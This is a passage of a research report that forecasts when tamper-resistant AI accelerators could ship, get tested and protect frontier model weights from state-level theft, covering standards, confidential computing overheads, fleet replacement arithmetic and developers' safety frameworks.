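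OpenAI's announcements of Jalapeño describe its speed, efficiency and cost but list no security features. OpenAI is most likely to add some in the third generation, because that chip was still being designed in August 2026. If OpenAI releases a generation each year, the third would arrive around the end of 2028. It would protect only inference unless OpenAI also designed it for training, which Jalapeño does not support.

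**AI-assisted design.** Jalapeño is also the best evidence so far that AI can speed up chip design. OpenAI's models explored possible circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying them. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance reduced the area of one type of arithmetic unit by 8% and of another by 10%. According to All About Circuits, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the effect on the timeline "very surprising to us".

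AI's share of the time saved is hard to estimate because OpenAI also spent heavily, kept the design simple and relied on Broadcom's experience. By 2022, before such models existed, Neuchips had reached tape-out in 18 months, though its chip was much simpler. The range in the table assumes that AI accounted for about a third of the 20 to 32 months by which Jalapeño beat the typical project, or 7 to 11 months, though later models may save more.

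Even a large improvement in design would not shorten manufacturing. If AI halved Jalapeño's 16 months before tape-out, the chip would still need 10 to 13 months afterward, for a total of 18 to 21. AI could do more to shorten the software delay that held back confidential computing. OpenAI's engineers used AI to get three models outside the original plan running fast on Jalapeño within two months. Security software needs slower review, and CPU makers have to supply some of it, but a 16-month gap between a chip and its working protections may no longer be normal.

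## Estimating the time for standards and testing

The design schedules above start when a vendor knows what to build and end when the chip ships. Missing standards could delay the start, and independent testing will probably add a year or more after shipment.

The first qualifying accelerator does not need most of the standards now being prepared. Its architects need to know which features buyers want and how much tampering the chip must withstand, but a large buyer could specify both in a contract. They need a shared interface only where the chip connects to another company's product. Data center rules and certificates can come after the chip, although more customers may buy it once they are in place.

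| Standard | When the chip needs it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware requirements, with a threshold for tamper protection | Before the architecture is final | SL5 Standard at version 0.1, with no threshold |
| Security for the PCIe link to the host | Before the design freeze, if the chip relies on it | Published; corrections and software still arriving |
| Encryption between accelerators | Before the design freeze | A vendor can use its own method unless it wants to connect to other companies' chips |
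| Method for attack testing | Before independent testing | None accepted |
| Certificate for cryptographic hardware (FIPS 140-3) | Before sale to buyers who insist on it | In force |
| Security rules for AI data centers | Not needed for the chip to ship | NIST analysis in draft |

### How long one interface standard took

PCIe is a useful case because processor makers, device makers and software developers all have to implement it the same way. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains it, has added two security standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the link and detects changes to it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and then give that device direct access to the machine's private memory.

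Without TDISP, the processor treats every device as untrusted. The virtual machine has to copy encrypted data into memory that the host can also read, and the device reads it from there. In AMD's design for Trusted I/O (AMD, 2023), which uses TDISP, the device proves its identity with a certificate, and the processor and device agree on keys for the link. The device then locks its settings so the host cannot change them while the virtual machine inspects them. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the processor lets the device read and write private memory directly.

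PCI-SIG had released IDE by late 2021. According to Solomon's *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (2023), TDISP followed after almost two years of work. It changed parts of IDE, so engineers who had already built IDE circuits had to check them again. In March 2023, AMD and Intel (2023) both published processor designs that supported TDISP. AMD had a head start because it had helped write the standard.

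Support in Linux, the operating system on most data center servers, took much longer. In December 2025, *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) requested that the first part be merged into Linux 6.19. This part covered only link encryption, and only on AMD processors. Three vendors had written code for their own chips, but they first had to agree on a common core.

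| Date | Event | Months since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Work on TDISP begins | About −24 |
| By late 2021 | IDE is available to chip designers | About −14 |
| By January 2023 | TDISP is available to chip designers | 0 |
| March 2023 | AMD and Intel publish supporting designs | 2 |
| December 2025 | Developers submit link encryption for Linux, on AMD only | 35 |
| February 2026 | AMD submits the second of four phases | 37 |
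| August 2026 | Current AMD processors support direct access, if the device and guest software do too | 43 |

Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists the four phases for Linux. The third adds direct access to private memory, which is the main benefit of TDISP, and the fourth adds full device attestation. So more than three years after TDISP was published, and about five after drafting began, developers were still adding basic support to the standard version of Linux. A cloud company can run unfinished code in its own version, so some customers may have had the feature earlier. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that systems without full support still use the older copying method.

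Nvidia did not wait for the standard before selling the H100, which encrypts PCIe traffic with a proprietary method and the extra copying. Customers had this almost two years before Williams's request, though they lost some speed because the standard was missing. In July 2025, Gu and colleagues still described trusted I/O as a promising future direction.

A qualifying accelerator would depend on TDISP even less. It would not trust the CPU, and it would receive the weights already encrypted, so they could cross an ordinary link.

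The three-year lag is more relevant to links between accelerators from different companies. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on these links and name UALink, an open standard, alongside Nvidia's NVLink. Nvidia can change NVLink on its own schedule, but AMD may have to wait for its partners because its Helios rack uses open connections.

Agreement among many companies also did not prevent mistakes. In December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws in IDE itself. One is a missing check that could let an attacker reorder traffic so that the receiver uses old data. The attacker needs physical or low-level access to the link, but IDE is meant to stop attackers with that access.

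SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* reports that the flaws affected processors already on sale, including some of Intel's Xeon 6 and AMD's EPYC 9005 chips. CERT lists Nvidia as unaffected. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the flaws as low severity, so they are no reason to abandon IDE. But they went undiscovered for about four years, and a chip that followed the specification exactly could still have them. PCI-SIG plans to correct them in PCIe 6.5 and 7.1, and CERT expects firmware and hardware updates.

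### Rules for AI data centers

The US government has called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers but has not written them. The request appears in the AI Action Plan, a White House policy document. NIST cites it in SP 800-239, the draft it published in July 2026 with its AI office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The draft analyzes how AI data centers differ from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It has one paragraph on vulnerabilities in the accelerators themselves, which covers data left in memory that the next customer could read and attacks that disturb GPU memory to make a model less accurate. The draft leaves the security of the building, staff and supply chain to a separate effort.

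Comments on the NIST document closed on September 25, 2026. NIST describes it as groundwork for future guidelines, which will be only part of a larger framework. For supercomputers, NIST similarly published a threat analysis and then a set of controls. Publishing detailed guidelines before 2028 would be quick, and they may not include chip requirements.

NIST's other relevant draft deals more directly with hardware but isn't a set of requirements either. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) presents an example of confidential computing for AI workloads in the cloud as a blueprint that others can copy and check. NIST published the draft, IR 8320E, on May 29, with comments due by July 13. Knoll works for Intel. The design could help a customer use existing chips, but it doesn't specify how much protection a vendor needs to build into a future chip.

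The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains why existing rules are a poor substitute. The think tank compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models, and found many of their controls still useful. But the standards assume that defenders can inspect traffic at a few boundaries. Most traffic in a training cluster flows between accelerators, and there may be no point at which to inspect it. Outside classified sites, the standards also rarely require enough control of electromagnetic emissions.

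The Foundation recommends adapting an established standard through an "overlay", a document that adds or changes requirements for a particular use. It suggests starting from NIST SP 800-53, a general catalog of security controls. The SL5 Standard is already an overlay on that catalog, so it may be easy to combine with NIST's work. Thiergart and colleagues updated the SL5 Standard in June 2026 but left it at version 0.1.

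Europe has moved faster. In May 2026, the standards body ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*. It covers confidential computing and isolating customers who share an accelerator, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. Isolating customers from each other is an easier requirement than keeping out the host's own administrator.

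None of these documents requires anyone to buy a more secure chip. IAPS argues that a standard would let governments write such requirements into procurement and export rules. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, which the department could then apply through its contracts. This could create some demand, but a vendor is more likely to redesign its main product for the few companies that buy accelerators by the hundred thousand. A procurement rule matters to the forecast only if it specifies chip features and covers a large share of sales.

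### What a FIPS certificate covers

The first certificate a vendor seeks will most likely be FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic module (the hardware and software inside a boundary the vendor defines), and NIST's validation program reviews the results. A forecaster can allow one to two years in total for preparation, testing and review. This is a planning allowance, not a current average. NIST's public list of modules in process is a better guide to the current queue.

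The process doesn't have to delay the first shipment, because a vendor can sell the chip while waiting for the certificate. The SL5 Standard requires FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3, the second-highest level, only for devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. It doesn't require a certificate for accelerators.

A certificate would still be useful evidence, because it would show that the chip uses approved encryption methods, handles its keys according to the rules and passed the physical tests for its level. A Level 3 module must erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. A Level 4 module must detect attempts to get in from any direction, which is closer to what a qualifying accelerator needs.

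But a vendor would probably draw the boundary around the security processor, leaving out the compute cores and memory that hold the unencrypted weights. Even a certificate for the whole package would mean only that the chip passed a fixed set of tests, and an OC5 attacker could use methods outside those tests. The certificate also applies to particular hardware and firmware versions, so a customer who installs an urgent security update may be running a version not yet certified.

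### Attack testing and a late flaw

In attack testing, a laboratory looks for any attack that works. For an accelerator, it would study the design files and then attack the chip from a hostile host. It would measure power use and emissions, and disturb the chip's voltage to try to make it skip a security check. Finally, it would open chip packages and try to reach the memory or keys before the chip erased them. This last step destroys chips, so the laboratory needs a steady supply.

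Outsiders can do only part of this testing today, because vendors keep their designs secret. Nevo proposes that CAISI or CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, maintain laboratories for testing attacks on AI hardware. He also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to run quarterly exercises in which they attack important AI systems, using unpublished software flaws and physical break-ins. Their teams would resemble an OC5 attacker much more closely than a commercial laboratory's team would, but the public might never learn the results.

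The testing milestone defined earlier requires at least a year of attacks on production units, so a pass will come at least 12 months after the laboratory receives them. A serious flaw could add much more time. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that security functions built into hardware are harder to tamper with than firmware, but also harder to patch.

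Suppose the first qualifying accelerator ships in October 2030, in line with the fast schedule for tamper protection, and the laboratory starts work that month. After nine months, the laboratory finds that a brief drop in voltage at start-up makes the chip skip the check on its tamper sensors. An attacker can then open the package without triggering the erasure. The fault is in start-up code permanently built into the silicon, so the vendor needs a respin.

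| Step | Time | Date at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Testing until the laboratory finds the flaw | 9 months | July 2031 |
| Designing and checking the correction | 3 months | October 2031 |
| Making and packaging new chips | 5–7 months | March–May 2032 |
| Checking them and starting production | 3 months | June–August 2032 |
| A full year of testing on the new version | 12 months | June–August 2033 |

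Without the flaw, the chip would have passed in October 2031, so the flaw delays it by 20 to 22 months. If the rules let the laboratory keep its results for unchanged parts and finish in four months, the delay falls to 12 to 14 months.

The vendor might also decide that a respin is not worth the cost. If it releases a new chip every October, the 2031 model would already be in production when the laboratory found the flaw, and would probably use the same start-up code. The vendor could fix the flaw in the 2032 model, which would pass in October 2033 at the earliest.

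Giving the laboratory earlier access to chips would help most. On recent schedules, the first physical chips arrive four to seven months before the first shipment. If the laboratory found a flaw in those samples, the vendor could fix it in a respin it needs anyway, and customers might see little or no delay.

No vendor has protected an accelerator in this way before, so a serious flaw in the first version seems about as likely as not. Such a flaw would delay the pass by almost two years, so even odds would add 10 or 11 months on average. A forecast for this milestone should give some probability to both an on-time pass and the full delay, rather than just adding the average.

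### Government knowledge of tampering and emissions

Nevo suggests that agencies license or release the government's restricted anti-tamper techniques to industry, and that federal small-business research grants pay for adapting them. Before releasing a technique, the agency that owns it would have to decide whether wider knowledge of it would endanger the weapons that rely on it. The agency could share it only with engineers who hold security clearances, but if a vendor then used it in a commercial accelerator, a state could buy the chip and take it apart. The government might also restrict exports of the chip, which would make the vendor less willing to use the technique. Agencies may therefore prefer to share general design lessons, or to test a vendor's own design in secret and report its weaknesses.

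The later classified techniques are released, the less they would help. On the fastest schedule for tamper protection, product design starts in mid-2028 and the architecture is final around January 2029. Techniques released in 2027 could shorten the research, but those released in 2030 would help only later generations of accelerators. No such release program is known to have begun, so a forecast should not assume that classified work will save any time.

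Emission control depends less on secret knowledge, at least for the building. The SL5 Standard already cites a government specification for shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. A developer can buy such shielding without waiting for a new chip. The shielding doesn't protect against someone with access to the inside of the rack, so chip designers may still need the government's methods for reducing emissions at the source.

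Other government resources are open to contractors but not to ordinary companies. Thiergart and colleagues mention network encryptors that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3, and the Trusted Foundry program, which gives government projects access to vetted chip manufacturing. A developer with a suitable government contract might be able to use both. Trusted Foundry could help with some components, but it does not provide a way to make leading accelerators in volume.

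### Whether standards or products should come first

IAPS wants the standard to come first, starting with current best practice and adding protection against state attackers in later phases. Customers, insurers and investors could then use it to compare companies, and governments could cite it in their rules. Vendors also need to know the threshold early, because one that builds tamper protection before anyone has agreed on it could spend years on a design and then learn that its main customers require something stronger.

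The case for building products first is that nobody yet knows which kind of tamper protection works on a chip that gives off a kilowatt of heat. A committee that chose a mechanism now might choose badly, and vendors would be stuck with it. Even experienced engineers can leave flaws in a specification, as they did with IDE. A company can also deliver protection before the shared standard is ready, as Nvidia did when it encrypted PCIe traffic. The disadvantage is that proprietary methods are hard for outsiders to check.

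AMD helped write the TDISP standard while designing a product to meet it, which suggests a middle course. For tamper protection, the SL5 Task Force could set the required result early and leave the mechanism to vendors. It might adopt the erasure threshold suggested earlier and specify how much time and money a laboratory must spend trying to defeat the protection. A detailed standard could follow once one or two designs had passed testing.

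If a large buyer or the Task Force sets such a threshold by the end of 2027, standards need not delay the first shipment. If vendors instead wait for NIST to finish guidelines that name chip features, they might not start until 2028 or later, and each year of waiting would delay the first shipment by about a year. A tamper threshold in a new version of the SL5 Standard or in a purchase contract would therefore be stronger evidence that the first chip will ship early than a final version of SP 800-239 would be.

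## Estimating how fast the installed fleet would be replaced

The first qualifying accelerators will join a large fleet of older chips. How soon qualifying chips provide more computing power than the older ones depends mainly on how fast sales are growing, because when sales grow quickly, most of the world's computing power comes from recently sold chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures the fleet in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

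### From sales growth to a share of the fleet

If sales have doubled every nine months (0.75 years) for long enough, the running total of everything sold also doubles every nine months. After t years, the total is 2^(t/0.75) times what it was at the start. Chips sold before the start then make up 2^(−t/0.75) of the total, and newer chips make up the rest:

share sold within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/0.75)

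After one year the total is 2.52 times its starting size, so newer chips make up 60% of it. After two years it is 6.35 times its starting size, and newer chips make up 84%.

This assumes that every chip sold from the first day qualifies. More realistically, the qualifying share of sales might rise evenly from zero to 100% over the first year. If g is the yearly growth factor, qualifying chips then make up 1 − (1 − 1/g)/ln g of the total after one year, which is 35% when g is 2.52. In the second year, no more non-qualifying chips are added while the total grows by another factor of 2.52, so their share falls from 65% to 26%, and qualifying chips reach 74%.

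The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Share after one year | Share after two years | Months to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 2.5× yearly growth, one-year changeover, no retirements | 35% | 74% | 15 |
| Sales grow 3.3× a year | 42% | 82% | 14 |
| Sales grow 2.3× a year | 32% | 70% | 16 |
| Sales have grown only 1.5× a year for several years | 18% | 45% | 27 |
| Changeover takes two years | 17% | 54% | 23 |
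| Every chip retires after four years | 36% | 76% | 15 |
| Qualifying chips level off at two thirds of sales | 23% | 49% | 24 |
| Qualifying chips level off at half of sales | 17% | 37% | Never |

The growth rates of 3.3 and 2.3 times a year are earlier Epoch AI estimates. The first covers all major vendors since 2022, and the second covers Nvidia alone since 2019. Retirement makes little difference in the base case because chips more than four years old are a small part of the total. It matters more when growth is slow. At 1.5 times a year, retiring chips after four years raises the two-year share from 45% to 56%.

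The two-thirds case is roughly what would happen if only Nvidia made qualifying chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Nvidia's share of the computing power in use in late 2025 at over 66%. But its competitors are growing. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026). Those TPUs have the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

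The H100's history gives a rough check on the base case. According to the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, accounted for about 44% of the computing power sold since the start of 2022 by the end of its first year on sale, and 64% by the end of its second. Its shares of the whole fleet were lower, since these figures leave out everything sold before 2022. Hopper was a very successful product from the largest vendor during an exceptional boom, and its share still fell short of the base case after two years.

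Chips take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A three-month delay lowers the base-case shares to 21% and 67%.

The shares also depend on how computing capacity is measured, because newer chips have improved more at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) gives the corresponding growth in 8-bit computing power as 2.6 times. At 4.6 times a year, the shares would be 49% and 89%. A forecast for the fleet milestone should name its measure in advance.

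### Whether the growth will last

The base case extends a trend measured over about two years to a chip that may not ship until the 2030s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, spending has to grow by about 70% a year for sales of computing power to grow 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would bring it to more than $8 trillion a year.

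That could happen if AI greatly speeds up the economy, but Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in spending may not continue past 2026. If spending levels off, sales will grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which is the 1.5× case in the table. If the first qualifying chips ship in late 2030, then in the base case they make up half of all computing power sold by early 2032. The 1.5× case, which deserves at least as much weight, reaches that point in early 2033.

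The fleet milestone covers only a named list of developers, and the leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, a developer that took the same mix of chips as everyone else would reach half in 13 months.

### Why a fast average can mislead

The number of unprotected chips can grow even as their share of the fleet falls. Suppose the fleet has 100 units of computing power when the first qualifying accelerator ships. In the base case, it has 252 units a year later, and 164 of them are unprotected because vendors kept selling ordinary chips during the changeover. After two years, the fleet has 635 units and the same 164 are still unprotected, so a thief has more ordinary accelerators to target than before the first secure one shipped.

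Those chips will stay in use for years. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. An ordinary chip released in October 2029 could therefore still be training frontier models in late 2033, three years after the first qualifying shipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still working. Shortages give owners another reason to keep older chips. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

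The average matters even less for the theft of one model, since a thief needs only one copy. If a developer placed copies at ten sites chosen at random from a fleet that was 74% protected, the chance that all ten were protected would be about 5%. At 95% protection, it would be only 60%. Developers don't choose sites at random, but to avoid these odds they have to control where every copy goes, including backups, test servers and copies that a cloud partner runs for its own customers.

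### Protection that nobody switches on

A qualifying accelerator with its protections turned off resists state attackers no better than an ordinary one. The best guide to how often protections might be left off is the use of confidential computing. According to Jain and colleagues, most inference runs without it, even on chips that support it.

There seems to be no public estimate of the share of installed accelerators that run in confidential mode. The nearest substitute is a July 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders by the market research company IDC (2025), in which 18% of organizations had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, reports that another 19% planned to deploy it within two years. Production use was highest in finance, at 37%, and IT Brief New Zealand reports 21% for government.

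These figures count organizations rather than chips, so a bank that protects one database on an ordinary CPU counts as much as a cloud company with a million GPUs. The share of accelerators in confidential mode could therefore be far below 18%. Some of the obstacles are human. VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestations and 75% lacked people with the right skills.

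Speed is the other possible reason, and measurements of the slowdown vary widely:

| Test | Loss of throughput in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| B200, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| B200, standard software | 30–40% |
| B300, standard vLLM software | About 26% |
| RTX Pro 6000, the same vLLM software | About 10% |

The B200 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, written by employees of a company that sells confidential computing. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) supplies the other two results and explains the gap. Arithmetic on the B300 runs at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. The delay comes from transfers between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, which normally overlap but must run one at a time in this mode. A faster GPU finishes its arithmetic sooner and spends a larger share of its time waiting for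 these transfers, so the same software loses a larger share of its speed on a B300 than on the slower RTX Pro 6000.

Engineers can remove much of the loss by giving the GPU more work per instruction and scheduling data transfers so they don't delay computation. An operator who doesn't do this would need many more chips. Work that needs 100,000 chips in ordinary mode would need about 2,000 more at a 2% loss and about 54,000 more at 35%. Buyers also need to test at full load, because in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode than in ordinary mode.

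A forecast of protected computing power should multiply the resistant chips' share of the fleet by the share of those chips that run with protection turned on. If, for illustration, a quarter of them did, the base case's 74% after two years would fall to 19%. A vendor could remove the need for this adjustment by building a chip whose protections can't be turned off.

### How many chips one protected model needs

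To protect its most dangerous model, a developer needs only enough qualifying accelerators to run that model, and possibly to train it.

One copy of the protected model fits on very few chips. Dean's assumed 5-terabyte model would fill 17 chips with 300 gigabytes of memory each, and a rack of 72 would leave plenty of room for users' data. The number of copies needed depends on how many people use the model. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Anthropic probably had over 1 million. For the protected model, 5% of OpenAI's total might be enough to serve staff and selected customers, while a general product might need a third.

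Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and might average 40% of that in a large run. At that rate, each chip would complete about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run would need about 160,000 H100s. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year, which implies that a run today would be about ten times larger and need 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than the roughly 1.5 million in Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center.

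| Use | H100-equivalents | Chips, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, in a 72-chip rack | 180 | 72 |
| Staff and selected customers | 85,000 | 34,000 |
| General product | 570,000 | 230,000 |
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 160,000 | 64,000 |
| Training run ten times larger | 1.6 million | 640,000 |

The conversion in the last column matches the average TPU that Broadcom shipped in 2026. A chip from 2030 should be much faster, but the models will probably be larger too.

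Epoch AI's figures imply sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. With 2.5-fold growth since then, sales would now be about 10 million a quarter. If a one-year changeover to qualifying chips began at this volume, it would yield a little over 1 million H100-equivalents of them in the first three months and about 6 million in the first six. A developer supplied first could have enough for limited use of its model within weeks and for the largest training run within about half a year.

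If training runs keep growing twice as fast as chip sales, each run will take twice the share of a quarter's sales that it took the year before, and training will be the harder case by 2030. Experiments that load the protected model's weights also need qualifying chips. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Supply limits and the order of the queue

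Tamper protection would add work to packaging, one of the worst bottlenecks in the supply chain. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to the processor, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. Tamper sensors would lower the yield of finished packages, so each working chip would take more of the scarce memory and packaging capacity. Packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, but that expansion used an established process. For a new process, the two-year changeover in the table seems at least as likely as the one-year changeover.

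The first chips will probably go to the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so unless they buy their own chips, their access depends on what their cloud partners order. A cloud company that can rent out every chip it has may prefer the fastest chips to the most secure ones, unless a developer commits in advance to paying for the secure ones.

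Google can assign its own TPUs to its own models, which would put it ahead if the TPU qualified early. Other developers would need to reserve chips before the chips ship and have a secured building ready to house them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so construction would have to start by late 2028 to be ready for chips that ship in late 2030.

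## Comparing the hardware date with the arrival of dangerous capabilities

Under mid-range assumptions, the first qualifying accelerator will ship in about May 2033. Some of the forecasters who follow AI research most closely now expect AI to take over that research in 2027 or 2028. The chip will probably arrive about five years after developers first need it, unless those forecasts are badly wrong or AI greatly speeds up chip development.

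### The hardware date

The table adds up the stages before the first shipment, in months from December 2026. "Assumption" marks a figure that no source supports.

| Stage | Early | Central | Late | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a vendor commits to all five features | 0 | 6 | 12 | Assumption |
| Tamper-protection research before product design starts | 18 | 18 | 36 | Ammann and Dalrymple's three years; starting product design halfway through is an assumption |
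| Product design, from requirements to chips on sale | 26 | 45 | 54 | Jalapeño (early) and the middle of an ordinary schedule (late); the central figure subtracts nine months for help from AI, an assumption |
| Delay until all the protections work | 0 | 8 | 16 | The H100's software (late); the other two are assumptions |
| Total to first qualifying shipment | 44 | 77 | 118 | |

In the early case, a vendor commits this month, designs as fast as OpenAI did and has its security software ready when the chip goes on sale. In the central case, it commits in mid-2027, perhaps because a large buyer has asked for the features, and designs at a more ordinary pace. In the late case, it also waits for a finished prototype before designing the product, and then has the same software delay as the H100.

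The other milestones follow from the date of the first shipment.

| Milestone | Early | Central | Late | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design announced | January 2030 | February 2032 | November 2034 | Seven months before chips go on sale, as with the H100 and the Vera Rubin rack |
| First shipment | August 2030 | May 2033 | October 2036 | Totals above |
| First secured site in operation | February 2031 | May 2034 | October 2038 | 6, 12 or 24 months after shipment; 24 is the time to build a large data center, the others are assumptions |
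| Independent testing passed | August 2031 | May 2035 | August 2039 | 12 months with no serious flaw, 24 with a flaw and a short retest, 34 with a flaw and a full retest; which case applies is an assumption |
| Most of the fleet replaced | February 2032 | July 2035 | July 2039 | 18, 26 or 33 months after shipment, including installation; the speed of the changeover and future sales growth are assumptions |

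Some of this work can overlap. Buyers can agree on a tamper threshold while the research continues, and builders can finish the secured site while engineers design the chip. Developers can also install chips while a laboratory is still testing them, though in the central case they would have replaced almost half their fleets before learning whether the chip had passed. Manufacturing and the year of attacks on production units must wait for the steps before them.

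The early date is much less likely than any single figure behind it. If each stage has a 25% chance of its early value, 50% of its central value and 25% of its late value, and the stages are independent, the chance that all four match the early case is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.2%. The research stage has a 0.75 chance because its early and central values are the same. The late date is even less likely, at 0.4%. Under these assumptions, the median across all combinations is June 2033, and 80% of the probability falls between October 2031 and February 2035.

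In practice, the stages are not independent. A vendor with a large government contract would probably start sooner, overlap more of the work and hire a bigger software team. Very early and very late dates should therefore get more weight than this calculation gives them, and 5% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance of a shipment by August 2030.

The hardware could arrive earlier than forecast if a vendor has already started the tamper-resistance research in secret, or if AI starts to help chip designers much more than it does now.

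### Developers' own security thresholds

A developer's safety framework is the most direct evidence of when the developer thinks it needs protection from states. No leading developer's published framework is known to require SL5.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Once a model crosses the policy's threshold for AI that can automate research, the policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not help anyone, "including those backed by top-tier states", cause a catastrophe. The policy adds that this would likely mean "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plan for this threshold includes "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious projects to find unusual defenses against the best-resourced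 attackers, but does not name a security level.

The policy names SL4, which is not meant to stop a state that makes a developer's model its top target. But under the policy, developers should also prepare for the strongest plausible attackers who have not joined a credible safety agreement. That implies SL5 whenever a leading state stays outside such an agreement.

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The lack of a suitable chip would therefore no longer oblige Anthropic to stop.

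OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "additional safeguards" during development for models that have reached, or are expected to reach, its Critical capability level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about the models that companies use internally, quotes this clause but says the details of the security measures are vague or missing. The highest security level recommended in the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was roughly aligned with SL4.

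Anthropic may already have crossed its research threshold. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI capabilities improve at twice the rate they would have without much help from AI, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the second test, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, argues that Anthropic has already met it.

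Her argument relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to which she did not contribute. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

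The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including every developer's models lowers the figure to 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was.

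A result of 1.9 is close enough to 2 that Cotra could be right, while 1.4 would leave Anthropic well short of 2. Outsiders cannot determine whether she is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecaster can reasonably date this trigger to November 2026 if Cotra is right and to some time in 2027 if she is not.

### AI that greatly speeds up AI research

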